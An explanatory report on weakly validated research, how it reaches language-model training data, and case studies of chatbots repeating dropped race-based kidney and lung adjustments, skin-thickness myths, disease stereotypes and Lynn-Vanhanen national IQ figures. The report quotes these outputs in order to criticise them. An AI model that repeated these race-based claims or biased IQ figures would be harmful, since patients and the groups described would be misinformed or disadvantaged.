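# Weakly validated research in language models' training data and what the models say about people

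## Published findings, replication and the text models learn from

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting the next word across trillions of words of text. Developers gather that text from web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers. People ask these models about many things, including how groups of people differ, what changes behaviour and which treatment suits which patient. Many answers to such questions come directly or indirectly from published research. A good part of that research is weakly validated, meaning that nobody has replicated the result, a replication failed, the journal withdrew the paper, or the methods could not support the conclusion.

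### How a finding can be wrong without fraud

Most studies of human behaviour test a hypothesis by calculating how likely data at least as extreme as those observed would be if no effect existed. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when this probability is below 5%, a threshold called alpha. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and it depends mainly on sample size and effect size.

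In 2005 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis combined alpha and power with the prior odds, R, meaning the number of true hypotheses that researchers in a field test for every false one. The share of significant findings that are true is then:

power × R / (power × R + alpha)

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses without cheating or making mistakes, and R is 0.25, so 200 of the hypotheses are true and 800 are false. At an alpha of 0.05, the false hypotheses yield 40 significant results by chance. If power is 0.5, the true hypotheses yield 100, so 100 of the 140 significant results are right, or 71%. If power is 0.2, the true hypotheses yield only 40, and the share drops to 50%.

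Real studies often fall near the bad end of that range. Nosek, Hardwicke and colleagues (2022), in *Replicability, Robustness, and Reproducibility in Psychological Science*, cite an analysis of 44 reviews that put average power to detect a small effect at 0.24, with no improvement between the 1960s and the 2010s. R is harder to estimate because nobody knows which hypotheses are true. Nosek and colleagues mention one estimate, for a sample of psychology findings, that put the median prior probability at 8.8%, which corresponds to an R of about 0.1. At that value, only about half of the significant findings would be true even with a power of 0.5.

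Selective publication makes the literature even less reliable to learn from. With power below 0.5, fewer than half of all tests should reach significance even if every hypothesis were true, yet 90% or more of the primary outcomes in published studies are significant. Nosek and colleagues find these figures hard to reconcile unless null results go unreported or researchers' practices inflate the positive ones. In the example with power at 0.5, a journal reader would see the 140 significant results and few of the 860 others. Published effects also look too large, because a small study reaches significance only when chance has pushed its estimate well above the true value.

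Flexible analysis also produces false positives. Researchers have to decide which participants to exclude, which variables to control for and when to stop collecting data. If they try several versions and report the one that worked, they are more likely to get a significant result by chance, so the real alpha is higher than 0.05. If it were 0.15 in the example above, with power still at 0.5, the false hypotheses would yield 120 significant results against 100 from the true ones, and the share of true findings would fall from 71% to 45%.

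The choices involved can all be defensible. From 2019, the US defence research agency DARPA funded SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme to study the credibility of social science. Its organisers gave the data from each of 100 papers to at least five teams of experts, who analysed them as they saw fit. The New York Times (2026) reported that all the teams arrived at roughly the original result in only about 57% of cases. Plain error also plays a part. When SCORE researchers reran the original authors' code on the original data for 143 papers, about 9% of the results came out completely different and another 14% matched only roughly.

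### Kinds of weak validation

Those exercises on old data are not replications. Nosek and colleagues use "reproducibility" for repeating the same analysis on the same data, "robustness" for trying a different analysis on the same data, and "replication" for testing the finding on different data.

An unreplicated finding is one that nobody has tested on new data. Published results are usually unreplicated, and that alone is little evidence about whether they are true. A result can also stay unreplicated for a long time. Archaeologists discovered an ancient hunting camp at Monte Verde in Chile in 1976 and dated it to about 14,500 years ago. No independent team rechecked the site for almost 50 years. The team that finally did concluded that people were there only 4,200 to 8,200 years ago, which the original researchers dispute.

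A finding fails to replicate when someone repeats the test on new data and does not get the same result. A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper. Editors retract papers for fraud or honest error, and sometimes for plagiarism or missing ethical approval, neither of which shows whether the result was right. Most failed replications never lead to a retraction, so a paper can remain in its journal with no warning long after specialists have stopped relying on it.

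Superseded findings are different again. They were often reasonable when they appeared, and then better evidence or a revised guideline replaced them.

A methodologically weak finding comes from a study with a fault in its design, such as a questionnaire that does not measure what its name suggests, a sample that does not represent the group in question, or a comparison that mixes two causes. Replication may not help, because a new study with the same design will have the same fault. Nosek and colleagues point out that a finding can be reproducible, robust and replicable and still be invalid.

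One paper can fit several of these descriptions, and a good answer depends on which ones apply. A user who asks about an unreplicated survey needs to know that nobody has checked its results, while a user who asks about a retracted paper needs to know that it was retracted and why.

### How often findings replicate

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature* in April 2026 by Andrew Tyner, Anna Lou Abatayo and many colleagues, reports SCORE's replications, the largest systematic estimate of replicability for research on people. The team started from 3,900 papers that 54 journals had published between 2009 and 2018 in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. They selected 1,500 candidates, began work on 198 and finished 164, which covered 274 claims, all of them positive results from quantitative research.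 The replicators collected new data for 98 of the papers and used existing data that the original study had not used for the other 66. They worked with the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed each plan before the work began. The median power to detect an effect of the original size was 99.6%.

Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) were statistically significant in the original direction when replicated. If each paper counts once instead of each claim, the rate is 49.3% of 164 papers. About 40% of the papers had a null result in replication, and nearly 10% had a significant effect in the opposite direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

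Some of that decline was to be expected, because the project replicated only positive results, and results selected for being positive include more chance overestimates than underestimates. The success rate also depends on how success is measured. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate comes from pooling the original and replication data, which includes the original result in the evidence used to test it.

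"About half" is not a reliable estimate for any particular claim. Within SCORE, replication rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the sample included only 13 education papers, and the differences between fields could easily be chance. Rates varied much more across earlier projects. In the review by Nosek and colleagues, 90% of 101 associations between personality traits and life outcomes replicated, compared with 62% of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* and 36% of 100 findings from three psychology journals. SCORE also left out qualitative research and null results, and its teams could replicate only what time, money and expertise allowed.

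A failed replication does not prove a claim false. If all 140 significant findings from the earlier example, 100 of them true and 40 false, were replicated with 95% power, 5 true findings and 38 false ones would fail, so a finding that failed would still have about a 12% chance of being true. But 95% power assumes the replication was large enough to detect the effect at its real size, which may be well below the published size. A study with 545 participants, the median among SCORE replications with a comparable effect size, has only about a 65% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10. At 65% power, 35 true findings would fail along with the 38 false ones, so a finding that failed would have a nearly even chance of being true.

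A replication can also fail because it differs from the original in some important way that nobody noticed, or because the replicators made a mistake. The original researchers often raise this defence, but the evidence for it is limited. Nosek and colleagues describe a project that reran ten earlier replications with much larger samples. One version used protocols that experts had reviewed and revised, and these produced little or no increase in the effects. A single well-powered failure should therefore lower confidence in a finding considerably without settling whether it is true. Tyner and colleagues think overconfidence needs fixing more than non-replication itself. By that standard, a model that calls a finding "debunked" after one failed replication makes the same kind of error as a model that repeats the original finding without comment.

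### From a paper to an answer

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in building a language model. The developer splits a large body of text, the pretraining corpus, into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model guess each next token. After every batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The finished model keeps the effect of these adjustments rather than the corpus itself, and wordings and claims that recur in the corpus tend to become more likely in its output. Pretraining rewards correct predictions of the text whether or not the text is true, so a sentence from a paper that later failed replication trains the model in the same way as a sentence from a sound one. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and ratings of its answers, which can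 change what it says on a subject.

A published finding can get into an answer by three routes: through the paper itself, through secondary accounts of it, and through retrieval.

The paper itself may be in the corpus, in whole or in part. The crawler that collected academic PDFs for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did not bypass paywalls, which favours freely posted papers. Other papers are included only as abstracts, which give the conclusion but seldom dwell on the weaknesses. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text, includes the abstract of every paper on the preprint server arXiv. Preparing papers for training can also remove context. *K2-V2* (2025), another open model, was trained on arXiv papers with the figures and reference lists removed.

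Secondary accounts include textbooks, news reports, encyclopedias, advice websites and later papers that cite a finding. For a famous result, these can outnumber the original by thousands to one. Developers remove copies, which cut the Olmo team's web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. But the method looks for identical or nearly identical text, so a hundred articles that each reword the same press release would probably remain. Some secondary accounts come from other models. In a later training stage on 100 billion tokens, Olmo 3 learned from 5.9 billion tokens of synthetic questions and answers based on Reddit and 3 billion based on Wikipedia, so a claim from a discussion thread can reappear in different words.

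Corrections have to reach the training data by the same routes as the original findings. A failed replication or a retraction notice is usually a separate document, which the developer may not have collected, and a copy of a paper saved before its retraction does not mention it. The data also lacks any correction published after it was collected. The web pages and academic PDFs for Olmo 3 stop in December 2024 and its Wikipedia text in March 2023, so its pretraining data contained nothing about the SCORE results of April 2026.

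In retrieval, a search system fetches documents when a question is asked and places them in the model's prompt before the model answers. This can bring in a retraction from last week, or a poor paper that was never in the training data. Much depends on whether the text comes with a source label, such as the journal, web address or retraction status.

Researchers can seldom tell from an answer alone why a model repeats a finding that failed to replicate. The model may have been trained on the original paper or on many retellings of it, or it may have just retrieved the claim through a search. It may also have generated the claim from related text, without any of these sources. To find the cause, researchers need to search the training corpus or, better, change the training text while holding everything else fixed and see whether the answer changes.

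### How much scholarly text corpora hold

Nearly all large training corpora include scholarly writing, and some open projects publish its share. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-trillion-token corpus whose papers came from the Semantic Scholar index through a collection called peS2o. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI replaced peS2o with its own crawl of 238 million PDFs, of which 108 million remained after filtering. In the summer of 2026, SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report*, on a large Korean model, and *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* also gave figures for their corpora.

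| Source | What the figure covers | Share of the training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Soldaini and colleagues | 38.8 million papers; 70 billion of 3,059 billion tokens | 2.3% |
| *Olmo 3* | Academic PDFs; 805 billion of 5.93 trillion tokens | 13.6% |
| SK Telecom | Academic papers, with a little legal and patent text | 16.7% in stage 1, 14.6% in stage 2 |
| *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* | Academic and wiki text together | 8.0% of the first phase |

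The rows are only roughly comparable because their categories differ. A crawl of academic sites probably also picks up theses, reports and lecture notes. Still, the increase from Dolma to Olmo 3 is large, and it happened within one institute in under two years. The shares describe the text developers chose to train on after filtering. They filter on qualities such as educational value and difficulty, the two that SK Telecom scores.

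None of these figures separates research on people from other research. Mathematics, chemistry and computer science fill much of the scholarly literature, and weak findings about social groups may make up only a small part of the 13.6%. A source's share also doesn't measure its influence on a given answer. The Olmo 3 mix contains about 320 times as much text from academic PDFs as from its dedicated Wikipedia and Wikibooks sources, but web pages make up 76.1% of the mix and would contain most retellings of a well-known study.

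Outsiders know far less about the training data of the most widely used models. Soldaini and colleagues wrote in 2024 that proprietary developers disclosed little or nothing about their data, and that some did not disclose even its size. The European Union's AI Act now requires providers to publish a summary of training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the amount of text as "more than 10 trillion tokens" and lists academic and research repositories among the most relevant sources OpenAI crawled, but it names no journals or websites and gives no percentages. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, gives the same size bracket. It mentions technical documentation, reference sites, document-sharing sites and physical texts that the company acquired, but does not list scholarly papers as a category.

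These two are typical. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls, although the official template calls for them. Stanford (2025) put the average transparency score of AI companies at 40 out of 100, down from the year before. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* identifies the acquisition and properties of training data as weak points.

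Outsiders cannot check whether a given paper, its retraction notice or the articles about it were in the training data for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They can document a model's output about a finding, but they can only infer the reasons for that output, and the inference is often weak.

### What counts as a model's belief

Here, a model "believes" a claim if it consistently asserts the claim or acts on it across differently worded questions and tasks. The word describes a pattern in the model's output and implies nothing about consciousness. A single answer cannot establish a belief, because models can give different answers to the same question and often accept its assumptions.

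Nosek and colleagues use the claim that increasing empathy reduces racial bias as an illustration. A researcher could ask a model whether the claim is true, ask whether the opposite is true, and offer the claim as one option among several. The researcher could then set a task in which the claim matters but isn't mentioned, such as planning a workshop for a company, and run every prompt many times. If the model endorses the claim in nine wordings out of ten but also endorses its denial in seven out of ten, the answers show a habit of agreeing. If it endorses the claim, rejects the denial and builds the workshop around empathy exercises, "belief" is a fair description.

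A researcher with access to the model's internals can also compare the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false", or train a simple classifier on its internal activity. Another method is to argue against the claim and see whether the model's answer changes. These measures may not agree, so a study that uses only one supports a narrower conclusion.

Reporting a research finding is different from asserting that it is true. The statement "a 2012 study found that X" can be accurate even if X is false, though a reader may well take it as an endorsement. Also, the best-supported answer is often that the evidence is mixed. A test that allows only "true" or "false" replaces that uncertainty with a belief the model may not show anywhere else.

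### Remembering, judging and using

A model that handles weak research well needs three abilities, and tests that mix them up are hard to interpret.

If a model's training data includes articles about a famous experiment that failed to replicate, the model can repeat their verdict without understanding what was wrong with the experiment. Direct questions about well-known studies mostly measure the model's memory of a study's later reputation.

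A model can also try to judge a study's methods, using the sample, the measures, the statistics and the plausibility of the hypothesis to estimate how far to trust the result. A fair test needs studies whose replication results could not have been in the model's training data, and this gets harder to arrange every year. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra gives 6 August 2026 as the date of some of its latest data, four months after the SCORE results came out, so a correct prediction about one of those 164 papers might come from memory. Olmo 3's pretraining data stop in 2024, so they could not include those results. Judging methods is hard in any case, and SCORE's leaders told The New York Times that the AI predictions the project commissioned were not yet accurate enough to use alone.

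The last is using that judgement when answering. People usually ask a chatbot how to run a workshop, teach a class or treat a patient, and rarely ask whether a named paper replicated. A model may correctly describe a study's failure when asked about it by name, then recommend the practice that rests on the study when asked for advice. A test that only asks about replications would miss this. Poor advice alone does not show that the model lacks the knowledge, so a researcher has to ask the same model both kinds of question to find out whether it lacks the knowledge or fails to use it.

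## Medical claims about race that guidelines have since dropped

For about two decades, doctors in the United States used equations that raised the estimated kidney function of Black patients by 16% to 21%. Professional bodies recommended a replacement in 2021. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) found that commercial chatbots still gave the old adjustment, along with cruder claims about race and the body. Judging those answers requires distinguishing between an average difference that researchers measured, the cause they assigned to it, and the correction that doctors made because of it.

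### How race entered the kidney equation

The glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, is the volume of blood plasma the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly requires an infusion and timed blood and urine samples, so doctors usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove. A high creatinine level suggests slow filtration, but it can also come from large muscles, a high-protein diet or certain medicines.

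In *A more accurate method to estimate glomerular filtration rate from serum creatinine* (1999), Andrew Levey and colleagues used 1,628 patients with chronic kidney disease and known GFR to build a better estimate. They fitted an equation to 1,070 of the patients by stepwise regression, a procedure that keeps the variables that improve the prediction, and tested it on the other 558. Ethnicity, coded as Black or non-Black, was one of the variables that stayed in. In the simpler version that laboratories later used, the equation is:

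GFR = 175 × creatinine^−1.154 × age^−0.203 × 0.742 (if female) × 1.212 (if Black)

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.4 mg/dl, the equation gives a GFR of 52, or 63 if his doctor records him as Black. Chronic kidney disease usually means a GFR below 60 for three months, so only the lower result suggests he has it. At a creatinine level of 3.3 mg/dl, the results are 19 and 23, and only the lower one meets the threshold of 20 for the transplant waiting list.

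The ethnicity variable was crude. Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023), in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, report that study staff assigned it, probably from skin colour, and that the analysis counted 87 Hispanic patients, 17 Asian patients and 23 others as white. The analysis included only 187 Black patients.

Even so, later US data also showed the average difference. A 2009 equation based on a larger pool of studies, including the 1999 patients, had a multiplier of 1.159 for Black patients. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) examined 1,248 US adults with kidney disease and found creatinine 10.7% higher in Black participants than in others of the same age, sex and measured GFR.

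The multiplier worked poorly in Britain. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity*, a study of 1,888 direct measurements, found that the 2009 equation overestimated GFR in Black patients by 19.7 units. Leaving out the multiplier reduced the error to 2.4 units.

### The muscle-mass explanation

Levey and colleagues supported the ethnicity term with earlier studies in which Black people had more muscle on average. Mohottige and colleagues say those studies used convenience samples and had no validated way of measuring muscle. The multiplier came from the kidney data, so it would have been the same size even if the muscle explanation had been wrong.

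Hsu and colleagues tested the muscle explanation. If muscle causes the difference, a race term should shrink towards zero once the equation also includes muscle. Their race term fell only from 12.8% to 12.4% when they added fat-free mass, which they estimated by passing a weak electric current through the body. A combination of several body and urine measures lowered it to 8.7%, leaving about two-thirds of the difference unexplained. Diet was an unlikely explanation because Black participants reported eating less protein.

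Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, answers that electrical measurements of muscle are imprecise, so adjusting for them removes only part of muscle's effect on creatinine. He cites a French study, with a modest sample, in which back muscle measured on CT scans accounted for almost all of the difference in creatinine between Black and white patients. Williams also thinks muscle explains why the multiplier fails outside the United States, because average fat-free mass is 47.5 kg among Black people in Ghana and 58.6 kg among Black people in the United States. If he is right, the multiplier used race as a proxy for body build, and that proxy worked only in the United States.

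Genetic variants may also help explain the link between African ancestry and higher creatinine. Sharma, Astore and colleagues (2025), in *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene*, studied 18,979 Americans of mixed African and European ancestry. They linked higher creatinine to variants near a gene for an enzyme that helps make creatine, which the body turns into creatinine. Accounting for a score built from ten variants removed the statistical link between African ancestry and creatinine. However, they chose the variants and tested the score on the same people, so the score still needs testing on new data. The main variant is found on about 41% of gene copies in African-ancestry groups and almost none in European ones. At that frequency, roughly a third of people in the African-ancestry groups would carry no copy of the variant, and one multiplier for all Black patients would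 still misjudge their kidney function.

The cause is therefore unsettled, and muscle mass may well be part of it. A chatbot overstates the evidence if it calls muscle mass either the established reason or a debunked myth.

### Adoption, removal and the case for keeping race

Many specialists first saw the 1999 equation as a step towards fairness, because the previous one was based on data from 249 men whose race was not recorded. According to Williams, more than 65% of North American laboratories came to use the 1999 equation. The international guideline body KDIGO recommended the 2009 version. *Students' perceptions on race in medical education and healthcare* describes how medical schools also taught the race adjustment and a similar one for lung tests.

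In 2019, several US organisations began to reconsider the use of race in estimating kidney function. A task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology compared 26 approaches, and its final report recommended a new creatinine equation with no race variable. The National Kidney Foundation announced the report in September 2021 in *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases*.

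Critics of the multiplier argued that it delayed care for Black patients, who develop kidney failure at two to four times the rate of white patients. One analysis that Mohottige and colleagues cite estimated that about a million more Black adults would be diagnosed with chronic kidney disease if the multiplier were dropped. Another estimated that Black patients would have reached the transplant threshold 1.9 years sooner without it. Critics also asked how a doctor should apply a yes-or-no race term to someone of mixed ancestry.

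Williams replies that treatment should depend on actual kidney function, and that the old equation led to the same recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR. By his figures, the old equation typically overestimated GFR by 3.7 units for Black patients and 0.5 for everyone else, while the new one underestimates it by 3.6 for Black patients and overestimates it by 3.9 for everyone else. He cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose a kidney disease diagnosis and 434,000 Black adults would gain one. NIDDK, the US government's kidney research institute, calls the new errors slight. Other defenders of the multiplier feared that lower estimates would lead doctors to underdose chemotherapy or withhold the diabetes drug metformin from Black patients.

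Much of this dispute arises from the use of creatinine. Hsu and colleagues found no racial difference in cystatin C, another substance the kidneys filter. For Black patients, an equation that used cystatin C without a race term was about as accurate as the creatinine equation with a race term. The task force recommended wider use of cystatin C alongside its new equation.

*The indispensability of race in medicine* (Lorusso and Bacchini, 2023) argues that researchers need racial categories to study the effects of racism, although it opposes automatically correcting test results for race and denies that biological races exist. Researchers can link air pollution to asthma without data on race, but they need those data to show that segregation exposes Black people to more pollution. The paper adds that some link between race and health remains after researchers control for income and similar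 factors. A chatbot that avoided race in every medical answer would omit these links between race and health.

### Lungs, skin and pain

Lung tests were also corrected for race. Lorusso and Bacchini describe spirometers, which measure how much air a person can breathe out, with software that lowers the "normal" value for a Black patient by 10% to 15%. The correction assumes that a lower average is natural for the group. If polluted air or poor housing caused part of that difference, the software counts damaged lungs as normal and can hide disease. The American Thoracic Society issued its official statement on race in lung testing only in 2023.

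Average skin thickness does not seem to differ between Black and white people. Omiye and colleagues say there is no difference and cite a 2000 study that used calipers and found similar thickness in white and Black women, which is narrow evidence for such a broad claim. Some medical students and residents in a 2016 study nonetheless believed there was a difference.

Doctors undertreat Black patients' pain compared with that of white patients, and this gap is well documented. The supposed cause is a belief, dating from slavery, that Black people tolerate pain better. No clinical formula includes this belief, but the 2016 study found that false beliefs of this kind influenced how trainees said they would treat patients.

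### Nine questions to four models

Omiye and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 (through ChatGPT), GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude between May and August 2023. Four physicians wrote nine questions based on abandoned formulas and the 2016 study of trainees. The researchers asked each model every question five times, each time in a fresh conversation, and two physicians checked all 45 answers from each model for debunked claims about race.

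| Subject of the question | Models that gave race-based answers | Standing of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function (two questions, one about a Black woman) | All four | Recommended practice until September 2021 |
| Lung capacity of a Black man or woman (two questions) | All four | Long-standing practice; official US reassessment in 2023 |
| Lung capacity in general | None | As above |
| Skin thickness | All four | Misconception among trainees |
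| Pain threshold | Mixed, but none from GPT-4 | Misconception among trainees |
| Brain size | None | Misconception among trainees |
| Genetic basis of race | Claude, in part of an answer | No guideline behind it |

The kidney answer that the physicians marked wrong had matched clinical guidance until about 20 months before the test. Most writing about these equations since 1999 would have presented the race term as correct, and a model that recited the 1999 or 2009 equation in full would include it. This is consistent with the race term appearing in answers whether or not the question mentioned race. The guidance on lungs had changed even more recently. These answers were out of date, which is a serious fault in medical advice, but a different one from inventing a difference in skin thickness, which could not have come from a guideline.

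The physicians also marked as false the claim that Black people's muscle mass raises their creatinine. On the evidence above, "unproven" would be fairer.

The wording of the questions probably also affected the answers. The models gave race-based answers about lungs only when the question named a Black patient, and naming one implies that a separate calculation exists for Black patients. "Tell me about skin thickness differences" also implies that there is a difference. The brain question was about whether a difference existed, and every model correctly answered no. But wording cannot explain all the results, because the pain question also implied a difference and GPT-4 rejected that premise in all five runs.

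Some faults appeared in only some of the five runs. If a model gives a bad answer one time in five, a single run will miss it 80% of the time, and five runs will miss it 33% of the time. The study counted any harmful answer as notable, so it is better evidence that such answers occurred than of how often users would have seen them. The kidney adjustment is the closest to a model belief, since it still appeared when the wording changed.

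These results describe models from 2023. Literature searches found no study that repeated the nine questions on models from 2025 or 2026. *Same child, different risk*, an August 2026 paper on bias in answers about childhood obesity, still cites the original findings.

### False beliefs and pain ratings

A false statement about biology does most harm when it changes how someone treats a patient. In *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, Deb and Rodman (2024) looked for that link by repeating the 2016 study with Gemini Pro and GPT-4 in March 2024. In the original study, 222 trainees rated the pain of one Black and one white patient from 0 to 10, then judged 15 statements about race and biology, 11 of them false. Deb and Rodman gave the models the same tasks, along with each trainee's age, sex and training year.

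Gemini Pro rated 24% of the false statements as at least "possibly true", compared with 12% for the trainees and 9% for GPT-4. The prompts described a trainee, so the models may partly have been imitating one.

Pain ratings did not differ significantly by race overall. But when Deb and Rodman pooled people and models, raters with more false beliefs were less likely to give the Black patient a high rating. The size of this effect is very uncertain (odds ratio 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.64). It is even less clear how far the effect applies to the models, because the interval comparing the effect in GPT-4 with that in trainees ran from 0.00 to 1,312.63, which is too wide to show whether the two differed.

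### Disease stereotypes in reasoning models

Later models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which might catch such errors. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models, OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025. They had the models invent 36,000 US patients across 18 medical conditions and compared the patients' race and gender with published statistics.

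In the typical condition, o3-mini overrepresented Black patients by 44 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 by 31. The share of at least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1. An earlier study with the same method found errors this large in 12 conditions for GPT-4, which overrepresented Black patients by 15 points in the typical condition. Docking and colleagues did not rerun GPT-4 with their own prompts, so it is uncertain whether the newer models are worse, but there is no sign that they are better.

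Many of the associations behind these patients are real, such as the higher rates of lupus and high blood pressure among Black Americans. The error is to treat a member of a group with a higher rate as the typical patient. If a group makes up 14% of the population and gets a disease at twice the rate of everyone else, it still accounts for only about 25% of cases. In a sample of 20 reasoning transcripts, DeepSeek-R1 chose a patient's race using phrases such as "more prevalent in" and no figures. Asking for one patient at a time may add to the problem, since a model that always supplies the most typical case will exaggerate the pattern even if it has the right statistics.

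Docking and colleagues asked models to invent patients rather than diagnose them, and did not test whether the stereotypes affect care. They suggest that patterns in the training data are partly responsible, as Omiye and colleagues had for the kidney and lung answers, but none of these studies traced an answer to particular training documents. The disease stereotypes could even come from sound prevalence studies that the models misapplied.

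## National IQ figures in AI search answers

The national IQ figures that appeared in AI search answers never had the backing of professional bodies, as the kidney equations did. In October 2024 the magazine WIRED reported that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, gave the average IQ as 80 in Pakistan, 45.07 in Sierra Leone and 75.2 in Kenya. Such figures trace back to a dataset that the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen first published in 2002.

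Test makers scale IQ scores so that a reference population, here Britain, averages 100 and about two-thirds of its people score between 85 and 115. About one Briton in 8,000 scores below 45 on that scale, yet the summary gave 45.07 as the average for a country.

### How Lynn and Vanhanen built the dataset

For their book *IQ and the Wealth of Nations*, Lynn and Vanhanen did no testing themselves but collected published studies in which researchers had given intelligence tests to people in a particular country. They adjusted older results for the Flynn effect, the rise in test scores over the 20th century, then averaged the results for each country. They had studies for 81 of 185 countries, and only one study for 34 of the 81. Many samples were small groups of schoolchildren, such as 50 teenagers in Colombia and 48 children in Equatorial Guinea.

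For the other 104 countries, more than half the list, they averaged the scores of countries they considered similar. El Salvador's score of 84 is the rounded average of their figures for Guatemala (79) and Colombia (88).

Vanhanen died in 2015, and Lynn prepared the 2019 version with David Becker, a German intelligence researcher. Becker redid the calculations from the original papers, dropped studies whose papers he could not obtain, weighted the rest by quality and put the data online. He still estimated missing figures from those of neighbouring countries, but now gave more weight to neighbours with a longer shared border. Kirkegaard (2019) reviews this version favourably in *Solid Numbers, Missed Opportunities* and discloses an unpaid affiliation with Lynn's institute.

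Becker also changed how the lowest scores were calculated. The tables that convert raw test results into IQs stop at a minimum, usually 60 or 65, and Lynn had given that minimum to any sample below it. Becker extended the tables downwards, so some samples fell into the 40s and Guatemala's national figure became 48. Kirkegaard concedes that such values raise serious questions about whether the tests measure the same thing in every country. The 2019 book recommends that researchers replace any score below 60 with 60. The figure of 45.07 for Sierra Leone looks like a product of the 2019 method. If it is, Google's summary displayed a number that the dataset's compilers had advised against using unadjusted.

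The samples remained poor in the 2019 version, which has measured scores for 131 countries and extrapolated scores for 72. *Average IQ by Country* (Warne, 2026) describes a 2022 audit by the demographer Rebecca Sear, of Brunel University of London. Angola's score comes from 19 people, about whom the dataset records only that they did not have malaria. Eritrea's comes from children in orphanages, and Namibia's from 103 children in an ethnic group that makes up about 7% of the population. Russell Warne is chief scientist at a company that sells an IQ test, and he defends IQ testing in general but objects to this compilation.

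### Which African samples to include

Random error from small samples would make some countries' scores too high and others too low. The more serious charge is that Lynn chose samples in a way that lowered African scores.

Lynn and Vanhanen put the average IQ of Black people in sub-Saharan Africa below 70. *A systematic literature review of the average IQ of sub-Saharan Africans* (2010), by Jelte Wicherts, Conor Dolan and Han van der Maas, used explicit rules for including studies and estimated the average at about 82. Lynn and a colleague, Gerhard Meisenberg, replied that many of the samples in the review came from an unrepresentative elite. They accepted 26 of its 44 samples, added two others and got an average of 69.

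*The dangers of unsystematic selection methods and the representativeness of 46 samples* (Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas, 2010) reports a test of that objection. Two doctoral students rated every sample without knowing its average IQ or whether Lynn and Meisenberg had accepted it. Wicherts, who knew both, made a third set of ratings. The raters considered whether the sample was random, whether it followed a scheme to match the population, whether the participants were healthy and of ordinary social background, and whether the original researchers had called it representative.

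If Lynn and Meisenberg had selected for representativeness, those five characteristics should have predicted which samples they kept. Together, the characteristics explained only 6.6% of the variation in inclusion, which was not statistically significant. A sample's average IQ explained 55.8%. They kept every sample that averaged below 70 and rejected every one that averaged above 85.

Individual decisions show the same pattern. Lynn and Meisenberg rejected a carefully drawn South African sample that averaged about 84 because it was well educated, but kept a convenience sample of African immigrants to Belgium that averaged 70, even though all of them had finished high school. They rejected a Nigerian sample that averaged 96 because the children attended a fee-paying school, but kept two others from fee-paying schools that averaged 59 and 72. They also kept a study of Sudanese children who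 had little experience with pencils. Those children averaged 50 on a test that required them to draw a man and 94 on a test that needed no pencil.

| African samples included | Average IQ on British norms |
|---|---|
| Lynn and Meisenberg's 28 samples | 69 |
| All 109 available samples, with 37,811 people | 76.5 |
| The nine samples that met at least four of the five criteria | 79.7 |
| Samples that met the rules of the 2010 review | About 80 to 82 |

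To lower the average of all available samples to 69, a researcher would have to discard the 57 highest-scoring ones, which contain about two-thirds of the people tested.

This is strong evidence that the selection was biased, whether or not Lynn intended it, but it does not establish 80 as the true figure. Wicherts and his colleagues wanted more research on whether Western tests are biased against Africans, and the available test-takers were not a representative sample of the continent. Scores also change over time. The Scientific American opinion article *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of 'Race Science'* cites a rise of 26.3 points in Kenya between 1984 and 1998. A single figure such as 75.2 therefore means little without a date.

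### The case for the dataset

Supporters reply that errors in individual samples matter less than the overall pattern, which other evidence confirms. Cremieux's popular defence, *National IQs Are Valid*, calls the 2002 estimates "replicable" and "meaningful". National IQs correlate closely with results from international school tests such as PISA, which assesses 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. These tests use much better samples, so the agreement is unlikely to be chance.

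Some support comes from researchers who have doubts about the dataset. Christopher Hassall and Thomas Sherratt used national IQs in a 2011 paper on the statistics of spatial patterns, which considered infectious disease as a possible influence on IQ. Hassall told Retraction Watch in *Do some IQ data need a 'public health warning?'* (2024) that PISA scores led to the same conclusions.

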